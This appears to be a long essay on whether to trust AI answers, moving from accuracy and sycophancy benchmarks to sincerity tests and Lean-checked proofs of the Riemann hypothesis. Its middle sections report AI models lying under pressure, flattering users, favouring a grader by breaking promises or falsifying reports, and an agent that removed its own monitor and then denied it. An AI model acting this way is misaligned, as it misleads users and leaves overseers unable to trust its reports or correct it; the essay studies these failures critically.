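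This is a very good record by the pharmacist's standards. The questions are the kind physicists face in their work, and the answers had not been published. Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leakage entirely, because some of the experts had used AI tools while solving their problems. They also ran each model only once, and 49 right answers out of 50 are consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. A physicist who gives the model another calculation of this sort has strong reason to believe the result. The test does not cover choosing which calculation to do, and the researchers still find current models weak at that.

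Models have also quickly become better at recalling facts. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark in November 2025, the best models had a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) only slightly above zero. On the latest version, from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% or so are partial answers or questions it declines.

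Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, although the model answers only 12% of all the questions wrongly. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%, probably because it cannot store many obscure facts and declines most of the questions. A user who wants a model to answer many questions correctly and decline those it can't answer has to look at both the hallucination rate and the accuracy.

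Models differ greatly in how often they admit ignorance. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up microbe names and asked them to assign each one to a category or reply that the species was unknown. The worst model assigned a category to 92% of the names, while GPT-5 nano, the best, did so for only 0.5%, slightly fewer than the much larger GPT-5.

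The evidence about health is thin for such an important subject. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, drew on 21 sources. Only five tested models or ways of reducing their errors, and the rest were reviews, conceptual papers and expert opinion. The sources differed so much in the models, settings and definitions they used that the reviewers could not combine them into a single error rate, and the review gives no figure for how often chatbots are wrong about medicines.

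### Carrying a score from one subject to another

GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the physics problems right. On an earlier version of the factual recall test, Artificial Analysis gave the same model a net score of 44, the best of any model at the time. The two tests differ in difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But someone who had seen only the physics result would have expected the model to give far fewer wrong answers about facts than it did.

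Part of the reason is that in a physics calculation the model can write a program, check the output and try again. It also seems to have learned a good deal of the published literature, since it solved 46 of the problems without the web. But it can't calculate an obscure fact that appeared once in the training text.

Accuracy varies even within general knowledge. On average across the models tested in *SSP-Bench* (2026), 31.7% of answers were wrong when the question called for a number or statistic, compared with fewer than 9% when it called for a year, decade or historical period. Suppose the pharmacist reads about the physics result and then asks a chatbot for 50 figures about medicines. She should expect one mistake at a 98% success rate, but about 16 at the *SSP-Bench* error rate for numbers and statistics. If the physics score has also persuaded her to stop checking, she will pass most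 of those mistakes on to patients.

Calibration does not carry over reliably from one kind of question to another either. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to state its confidence in answers to three kinds of question. On trivia, it stated 92% on average and was right 94% of the time. On school science, it stated 93% and was right 73% of the time. On maths word problems without a worked explanation, it stated 92% but was right only 24% of the time. A user who had learned from the trivia questions to trust the model's stated confidence would have been badly misled about the maths problems. Newer models are much better at maths, but the same danger remains.

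A model's rank among its competitors can also change with the subject. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis found that models from three companies led in the six areas it tested, and advised people to choose a model for the subject they needed rather than for its overall score.

The pharmacist's best evidence will come from her own questions. She can keep a log of each question, the chatbot's answer, its stated confidence and the answer in a reliable drug reference. If she sorts the log by kind of question, she may find that the chatbot is excellent on common drug interactions and poor on doses for children. After a few hundred entries, she can work out an error rate and a Brier score for the most common kinds of question. When the company replaces the model, she will have to test the chatbot again, because most of her evidence will be about a program she no longer uses.

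## Testing whether a machine says what it takes to be true

The pharmacist's log shows how often the chatbot is wrong, but not why. The chatbot may have called a dangerous pair of medicines safe because nothing in its training pointed to the danger, which would be a failure of competence. Or it may have had the right information, and would have called the pair dangerous if the question had not begun with "I've taken both for years and feel fine." That looks more like a failure of sincerity. The nearest thing to sincerity in a machine is output that matches what its internal states represent as true.

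Suppose the two medicines really are dangerous together. There are four possibilities:

| | The machine represents the pair as dangerous | The machine represents the pair as safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Output matches** | "Dangerous" (true and sincere) | "Safe" (an honest mistake) |
| **Output does not match** | "Safe" (false and insincere) | "Dangerous" (true by accident, but insincere) |

The two "safe" answers look identical in the log, and so do the two "dangerous" ones. In an accuracy test, an answer that is true by accident gets full marks, and an honest mistake scores no higher than a lie.

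An honest mistake, which most hallucinations seem to be, will probably recur however the pharmacist asks, and a better drug list may fix it. An insincere answer depends on who is asking and what they seem to want, so a good score on neutral questions does little to rule out insincerity.

### Whether a machine has anything to be insincere about

An obvious objection is that a machine has no beliefs for its answers to contradict. A comparison in Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) helps to explain this. If you ask an actress whether she is Danish, she will say no, but in the third act of *Hamlet* she will say yes. We know which answer is real because she has a life offstage. Šekrst argues that a language model has no equivalent of that life, since everything it outputs comes from the same process of predicting tokens. She is writing about what models output about themselves, but if her point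 also holds for what they output about medicines, it would be arbitrary to call one of a model's answers its real view and another a lie.

Functionalists can reply that a mental state is defined by what it does. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and if it fits the model's answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also direct a traveller to Paris if she asks the way to the French capital. The paper leaves open whether this is belief in the human sense.

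This reply works well for facts that a model uses in many ways. If a chatbot warns one patient about a pair of medicines, explains to another why they interact and leaves the pair out of a treatment plan, it has a stable belief in this sense, and it would contradict that belief if it later called the pair safe. The reply doesn't work for Adam Kalai's birthday, for which a model gave three different dates. The model has no such belief about the date, so it can't be insincere about it.

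*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and gives no reason for doubt, a set of components inside the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a revised one. If there was a right answer to suppress, the model has some internal state that its output can fail to express. Language models do this while working normally, though Bernard Williams would have called such a machine broken.

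A liar says something that doesn't match what she takes to be true, and intends her hearer to believe it. Ren and colleagues build that intention into the situations they describe to the model but do not test for it separately, so they claim slightly more than they measure when they call a mismatch a "lie". But someone deciding whether to believe an answer can ignore the intention, because the mismatch misleads her either way.

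### Asking with and without pressure

The most direct test of sincerity is to ask about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that favours a false answer. MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built, does this with 1,500 examples written by people. Each concerns a fact that researchers can look up, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, and the test runs as follows:

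1. A prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement.
2. Separate prompts ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the model's answers are consistent.
3. A second language model works out what each response claims, and a program compares the claims.
4. If the statement under pressure contradicts the model's consistent neutral answer, it counts as a lie. Evasions and cases with no consistent answer go into a separate group.

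Accuracy is a separate measure that compares the neutral answer with the truth. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time.

The researchers tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%, and no model plainly stated its belief in more than 46%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, so the lie rates don't describe current ones, but the correlations are still a reason not to treat a rising accuracy score as evidence of honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a later test of the same kind, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty.

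MASK's honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so it overstates the honesty of models that dodge the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73%, although it evaded or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of the examples. A model that evaded every awkward question would score 100%. The pharmacist would prefer an evasion to a falsehood, but she couldn't use either to advise her patient.

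The test also ignores omissions. A chatbot that truthfully describes a painkiller's benefits but leaves out the risk of bleeding would pass. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, some of which involve asking the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. A model that complies is helping its user deceive other people, which is a serious fault but weak evidence that it would deceive the user. The test of company agents that denied customers what they were owed is closer to the user's situation, because those agents misled the person asking.

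### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, often at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it in three ways: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it mirrors the user's opinions on subjects like politics, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. Earlier studies found a lot of all three. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), models in one study switched to the user's answer 58% of the time, and models in another affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

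*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a design close to MASK's, comparing seven models' independent judgements with what the same models tell the user concerned. In one set of cases, people asked whether they had behaved badly. All seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, shifted from "you were in the wrong" to "you were not" significantly more often than the reverse. On unpopular opinions, the models rarely went from disagreeing to agreeing. More often, they partly agreed when judging independently, then either fully endorsed the opinion or took no position when answering the person who held it.

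Newer models are not always better. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy and scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, while the generation between them did clearly worse. More sycophantic responses also tended to be less truthful. Anthropic reports a small improvement in its own models. In the company's automated audit, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a ten-point scale and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, over about 4,000 investigations each. Both scores are low, though an average can hide a few very bad answers.

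Tests that count changed answers can be unfair, because a model should sometimes change its answer. Suppose the pharmacist asks two chatbots 100 questions about whether a pair of medicines is safe to take together, and each gets 80 right. She then asks "Are you sure?" after every answer. The first chatbot changes 8 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones, so it ends with 88 right. The second changes half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, so it ends with 50 right, no better than tossing a coin. A test that used only questions the chatbots had first got right would show that the second is worse, but not that challenging the first improves its accuracy.

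*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) finds a different weakness: each benchmark fixes the wording of its objections and the number of turns. It cites evidence that a model's measured sycophancy changes substantially depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion, so a chatbot that keeps its answer under one script may change it under another. *FIGS* (2026) adds that many tests do not score flattery that leaves the answer unchanged, and do not separate acknowledging someone's worry from endorsing an unsupported claim. For example, a doctor can say "I can see why that frightened you" without agreeing that the patient has cancer.

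Not every sycophantic answer is insincere. Chen and colleagues found that when a user states an opinion, it enters the model's calculation early and biases which answer the model retrieves. This is closer to wishful thinking than to lying, since the model may never retrieve a better answer that its output could contradict. Insincerity better describes a model that changes its answer when the user merely asks "Are you sure?", because the model is suppressing an answer it had already given. The user gets a bad answer in both cases, but a test that looks for a mismatch between output and internal state might catch only the second.

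### Comparing the output with what is inside

A more ambitious test is to look inside the model for a representation of the truth. Researchers run the model on many true and false sentences, record the numbers it computes, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. They then look for the same pattern while the model answers a new question. If the model outputs that two medicines are safe while its internal numbers match the pattern for false sentences, the output is insincere in the sense used here.

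The pattern may track something that merely accompanies truth. If the true sentences in the sample were also more familiar, the researchers may have found a detector of familiarity, and a popular falsehood would then register as something the model takes to be true. Intervening gives better evidence because it can test for causes rather than correlations. When Chen and colleagues switched off the components that carry the user's stated opinion, sycophancy fell substantially and accuracy on facts stayed largely the same, which shows that those components helped cause the model's agreement with the user.

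Ren and colleagues also found that adjusting internal representations made models somewhat more honest. But the pharmacist cannot examine the internals of a commercial chatbot, so she has to rely on its developer, or on outsiders with access, to run such tests and report the results truthfully. Hardwig's point about character therefore applies to them too.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

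All these tests have trouble detecting a model that is honest only because honesty scores well. When an automatic check, or grader, scores a model's outputs during post-training, developers hope the model learns to do what they want. It might instead learn to do whatever the grader seems to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

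In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to test whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

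Both copies then did a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although they needed it to finish. A model that follows the leadership should break its promise more often in the second copy, and one that follows the grader should break it more often in the first. The researchers measure the difference as

gap = *R*(grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty) − *R*(grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished)

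where *R* is the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, and in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to those of users and of the leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little, so the grader's growing influence came from something specific to the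 grader.

The researchers used documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please one party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the model trained to please users preferred users to the grader. In a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

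The experiment shows that training can make a model's honesty depend more on whether honesty appears to earn a reward, even as the model becomes more capable. But the evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, without safety training and mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The 87% rate of broken promises therefore can't be assumed to apply to the version of o3 that people used, or to any current chatbot.

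Such a model is like the mechanic who is honest only when his customers are likely to check. It might do very well on MASK if the questions looked like ones a grader would score. If developers then trained it on its failures, it might learn more about what graders want without becoming more sincere. A grader that cannot tell whether an answer is right can reward only what looks right, so the pharmacist should worry most about questions where mistakes are hard to spot. Her log contains none of these, because she can record a verdict only when she has a reliable reference.

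In the reasoning they wrote before answering, some versions of o3 openly discussed what the grader would accept. But a model can take the grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker check on what the most advanced models do.

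Models also make false statements about their own conduct outside experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent moving a program to a new system had removed the part that monitored the agent's behaviour, then told the user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard and had taken a routine coding instruction as permission to remove it. Ignorance is therefore a less likely explanation than it would be for a wrong answer about an obscure birthday, though the agent may have lost track of what it had done. OpenAI suggested that the removal might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

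### What machines say about themselves

The agent's denial was a statement about its own actions. Chatbots also make statements about their inner states, such as "I find this problem interesting" or "I don't have feelings". The sincerity of these statements is much harder to test because there is no agreed way to find out whether they are true.

Šekrst proposes that a machine's first-person statement about its own state is evidence only if it meets two conditions. The "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement, and the state it describes must help to cause the statement. The second condition also applies to ordinary testimony. If someone tells you it is raining, you have reason to believe it because the rain is part of why she said so. A recording of her saying so last year has the same words but isn't evidence that it is raining today.

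Šekrst studied where models' statements about themselves come from, using Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small models whose developers published versions from many stages of training. She put the same forty items to 66 versions from the first stage of training and to later versions of OLMo 2, then counted phrases in the training texts. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens that Pythia learned from. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection of web text, a close stand-in for the one OLMo 2 learned from, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations that developers used to teach OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. The denials therefore came mainly from a small set of texts that people had chosen.

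The finished OLMo 2 model's answers also varied with the wording of the prompt. When Šekrst asked "Are you conscious?", it denied being conscious in 23 of 25 attempts. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When she only asked for a single word without hedging, the denials fell to 15. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as walks by the river and birdsong.

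An answer that depends this much on the wording is poor evidence for or against an inner state. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to have it. Her models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, so a larger model might answer more consistently. But consistent answers would not be sufficient evidence, because training can also make a model repeat the same sentence in every context.

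*The Inconsistency Critique* objects that people usually accept what a chatbot tells them about history, and often take its reports of uncertainty seriously, but dismiss anything it says about feelings or experience without examining it. If the reason is that the model learned to talk about feelings from human writing, the same reason should count against the date it gives for the Battle of Hastings, which it also learned from human writing. People also tend to take a machine's denial of feelings at face value but dismiss its claims to have them as products of training. The paper argues that a machine's statements about feelings should be assessed in the same way as its other statements, even if the result is that nobody should believe them. It does not argue that machines have feelings.

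The best answer to this argument is that a model's statements about history and about its own feelings have different origins. Historians wrote "1066" because of evidence that the battle took place then, and the model learned the date from texts that depend on their work. The texts about feelings depend on their writers' feelings, which don't show whether the model has any. *The Inconsistency Critique* replies that human reports of pain have not been checked from outside either, and that people trust a chatbot on history mostly because they can verify what it tells them. It also asks what evidence about inner states a sceptic would accept, since one who would accept none has decided the question in advance.

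Šekrst's second condition largely answers the reply about human pain. People learn to talk about pain from others, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their state, since the reports change with the strength of the stimulus and stop under anaesthesia. The same standard can therefore justify different verdicts on people and machines, at least for now. But *The Inconsistency Critique* is right about denials, and right that sceptics should say what would change their minds.

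Šekrst says that to test whether a model's reports reflect its internal states, researchers would have to identify a state without relying on those reports, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the report changed to match. She describes an experiment by Lindsey that comes close. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model about it. Under favourable conditions, the most capable Claude models reported the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never reported one when nothing had been inserted. This is some evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal activity, though the experiment did not test whether models have feelings. Reports that miss about four out of five cases would also be of little practical use.

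Some statements a chatbot makes about itself are much easier to assess. If it says it is 80% sure of an answer, someone can check how often it was right when it said that before. If an agent says it left the monitor in place, someone can look at the code.

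## Checking the claim instead of trusting the source

Anyone who reads the code can see whether the monitor is there, without deciding whether the agent is honest. Arithmetic claims can be checked the same way, such as a chatbot's claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but multiplying them takes a minute. If the product is right, it doesn't matter whether the chatbot calculated, guessed or meant to deceive. A check can replace trust in a source when it takes less work than finding the answer and doesn't rely on the source's word.

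In November 2026, mathematicians checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in much the same way. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, one of the most famous claims in mathematics, in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

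Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of computer code, not as a conventional paper. Reading them at one line a second would take more than six months without a break.

### What Lean checks

The code is in Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language for writing mathematically precise definitions, statements and proofs. It works roughly like this:

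1. Someone writes the statement to be proved, using definitions from a library. The main one, Mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.
2. A person or a program writes a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into small steps that use only its rules of logic, its axioms and theorems it has already checked.
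4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Unless the kernel has a bug, it accepts a proof only if the steps follow the rules, even when the proof comes from a language model that guesses, flatters or seeks reward. So nobody has to test the model's competence or sincerity first.

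But the kernel cannot check that a statement means what people think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

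If a Lean statement is false, at least nobody can prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the proof of the conjecture itself was checked in Lean, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed it was.

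### How the community certified the proof

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct, using four criteria from the Xena post:

- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before, so nobody had written it to suit this proof.
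- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file of raw proof steps.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

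The checkers worked on an exported file that could not run code. This mattered because Lean files can contain programs, and a malicious program might have interfered with the check.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second kernel checked the roughly 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version, also written with Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

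### What a reader still has to rely on

Somebody still has to understand the statement. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and uses standard definitions, but it still has to exclude the point 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean requires one. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of this theorem. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false.

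The kernel might also have a bug. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. When he wrote *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not seen a model do this unless asked to. Using several checkers helps. If each of three had a 1% chance of accepting a false proof, and their faults were unrelated, all three would accept it one time in a million. If they shared a mistake, the chance could be much closer to 1%. Breitner's checker, con-leche, therefore comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one, assuming that set theory is sound.

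Axioms need checking because Lean lets users add their own. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rubinstein found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. No computer can prove these consistent without assuming something else. But Hales cites a 1997 result in which Benjamin Werner translated a version of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets, so a contradiction in Lean's logic would mean a contradiction in that theory too.

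A faulty memory chip could also spoil a check, but faults on dozens of machines are extremely unlikely to all give the same wrong result.

Finally, most readers will never run Lean, so they rely on people who say they did. Rubinstein ran his check with Claude Code, a tool made by Alpöge's employer, which might worry a suspicious reader. But he published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the check, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others ran checks of their own. If one of them had lied about the result, a stranger with a large enough computer could have exposed it. Readers of the 99-author physics paper were in a much worse position, because no stranger could repeat those measurements.

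### Knowing a theorem by proof or by testimony

Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases. A computer checked these in about 1,200 hours, which was more work than anyone could go through by hand.

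In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. His argument went roughly like this:

1. A traditional proof is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works.
2. Nobody can survey the part of this proof that the computer did.
3. The evidence for that part is that a reliable machine ran a sound program and reported success, which amounts to the result of an experiment.
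4. So either mathematicians have not proved the theorem, or proofs can now include experimental evidence.

Tymoczko preferred to say that the idea of proof had changed. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, so brilliant that his colleagues began to accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" had the same form. The difference was that people had good evidence that computers were reliable.

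Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that traditional proofs depend on experience too. Someone who does a long calculation on paper relies on her record of getting sums right and on the writing not changing. This weakens Tymoczko's contrast but does not remove it, because she can go over her calculation again and see why each line follows from the one before.

Tyler Burge argued instead, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), that someone could know a theorem from a computer's output a priori, meaning that her justification does not rest on observation. She has to look at the screen, just as a student has to look at the page to follow a proof in a textbook, but in neither case is seeing the text part of the justification. In Burge's view, people are entitled to accept an intelligible message as true unless they have reason to doubt it, since such messages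 normally come from a rational source, and a computer can pass on the rationality of its designers.

Language models are awkward for this view. They can easily produce an intelligible but false proof, so intelligibility is now much weaker evidence of a rational source. Burge could answer that knowing this gives people a reason for doubt. That is a fair defence of the principle, but a reader who has only an AI-written proof in ordinary prose still has little entitlement to believe it without the check.

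How someone knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true therefore depends on what she has done. A mathematician who runs the checkers herself knows it much as Tymoczko described, from a very good experiment. Someone who only reads her report knows it by the mathematician's testimony, not Claude's. Probably nobody yet knows it by having surveyed the whole proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but as of 22 November it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. This doesn't weaken a reader's reason to think the theorem true, though she might feel cheated by it.

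The four-colour theorem is among the results that mathematicians have since checked with a proof assistant. This dealt with doubts about the original program, but a computer still had to work through the cases, so the proof remained unsurveyable.

### Whether a verified answer is enough

Some mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands misses the point of their subject. The Fields medalist Terence Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October lecture at Caltech, that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable goals. He thinks it was a good proxy when proofs were scarce and finding one usually required deep expertise, but has become a bad one now that AI can supply proofs in bulk. Sanderson (2026) describes the same worry in *If math is more than proof* and proposes giving academic credit for good explanations, as mathematicians have long done for proofs.

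In *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至*, a Chinese report on the lecture, 文婷 (2026) describes Tao's five stages in solving a problem: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians absorb it, and making it part of the standard theory. The Riemann hypothesis got through two of these stages in about a day. The last stage is slow because someone has to find more natural arguments and connect them with everything else.

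Tao also imagined an AI that is told to find a cancer treatment that will pass a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. It produces a mixture of unknown chemicals. A model predicts that the mixture kills cancer cells, Lean verifies the mathematics, and the mixture passes the trial. Nobody knows how the AI found it, or whether it is a real treatment or exploits a loophole in the trial. Tao asked whether a patient would want at least one expert to understand the mixture before being injected with it.

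Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course take the treatment. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, thinks defenders of understanding lose this argument whenever they treat understanding as a state of mind added to a correct answer. She defends it instead on the grounds that if the treatment fails, or a paper's claims do, somebody has to be able to say what the claim rested on and respond to the challenge. Others ask why that should matter if verification has been solved.

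The critics are right that the dying patient, with no other treatment left, could reasonably accept a drug that had only a 20% chance of working, but her choice does not settle what anyone knows. They are also right about the Riemann hypothesis, if the question is only whether it is true. *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Angjelin Hila, Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) calls Lean-certified proofs the sharpest case of reliable knowledge that people no longer need to understand to use. Hales values mathematics mainly for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and formal checking serves both.

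Tao and Hullman have the better argument about the cancer drug, because Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model of cancer cells, but not that the model is accurate. The trial is a check on the model, but only for the outcomes the doctors measured, in the patients they enrolled, for as long as they followed them. If the trial counted tumours on scans, a drug that made tumours harder to see would appear to work. A doctor who understood how the drug worked might notice this, or see why it would be dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. Understanding can therefore be an extra check in cases that nobody has tested.

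### From proofs down to personal advice

Terence Tao told a committee of the US House of Representatives in December 2026 that AI excels at tasks where people can quickly and reliably check the result. He warned that on other tasks it may take dangerous shortcuts, and that tests good enough to catch human fraud or error may not be good enough for a very capable model (Tao 2026, *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*). Most answers people ask a chatbot for are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a matter of taste.

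Formally checking a proof used to take a great deal of work. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years putting the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, into a form a computer could check. In 2026 Anthropic's system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Xena author's own computer couldn't compile its 13 million lines, so Anthropic lent him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The strictest check of the short Riemann proof took Rubinstein five hours. A successful check doesn't establish whether the theorem applies to a particular use.

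Testing a program by running it is easier than proving it correct, but less conclusive. Suppose a chatbot writes the pharmacist a program that works out children's doses from their weight. In a few minutes, she can compare its answers with the correct doses for 20 children. Even if all 20 match, the program might still go wrong for a premature baby, and it will more than double the dose if a nurse enters pounds instead of kilograms. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program behaves properly in every case. Amazon's cloud business does something close to this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every case for the model, but only the tests provide evidence that the program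 customers use matches it.

When a chatbot cites a source, a reader can check the claim by opening the source and reading the relevant part. This takes a few minutes, or an afternoon if the source is a long technical paper, and it would have exposed Google's false summaries about the two German publishers. But it doesn't show that the source is right, or that the chatbot hasn't left out others that disagree. Provenance records have the same limit. A reader who wants to go further has to judge the source's author, usually by what other people say about that author, and then faces Hardwig's problem of depending on people whose work she can't assess.

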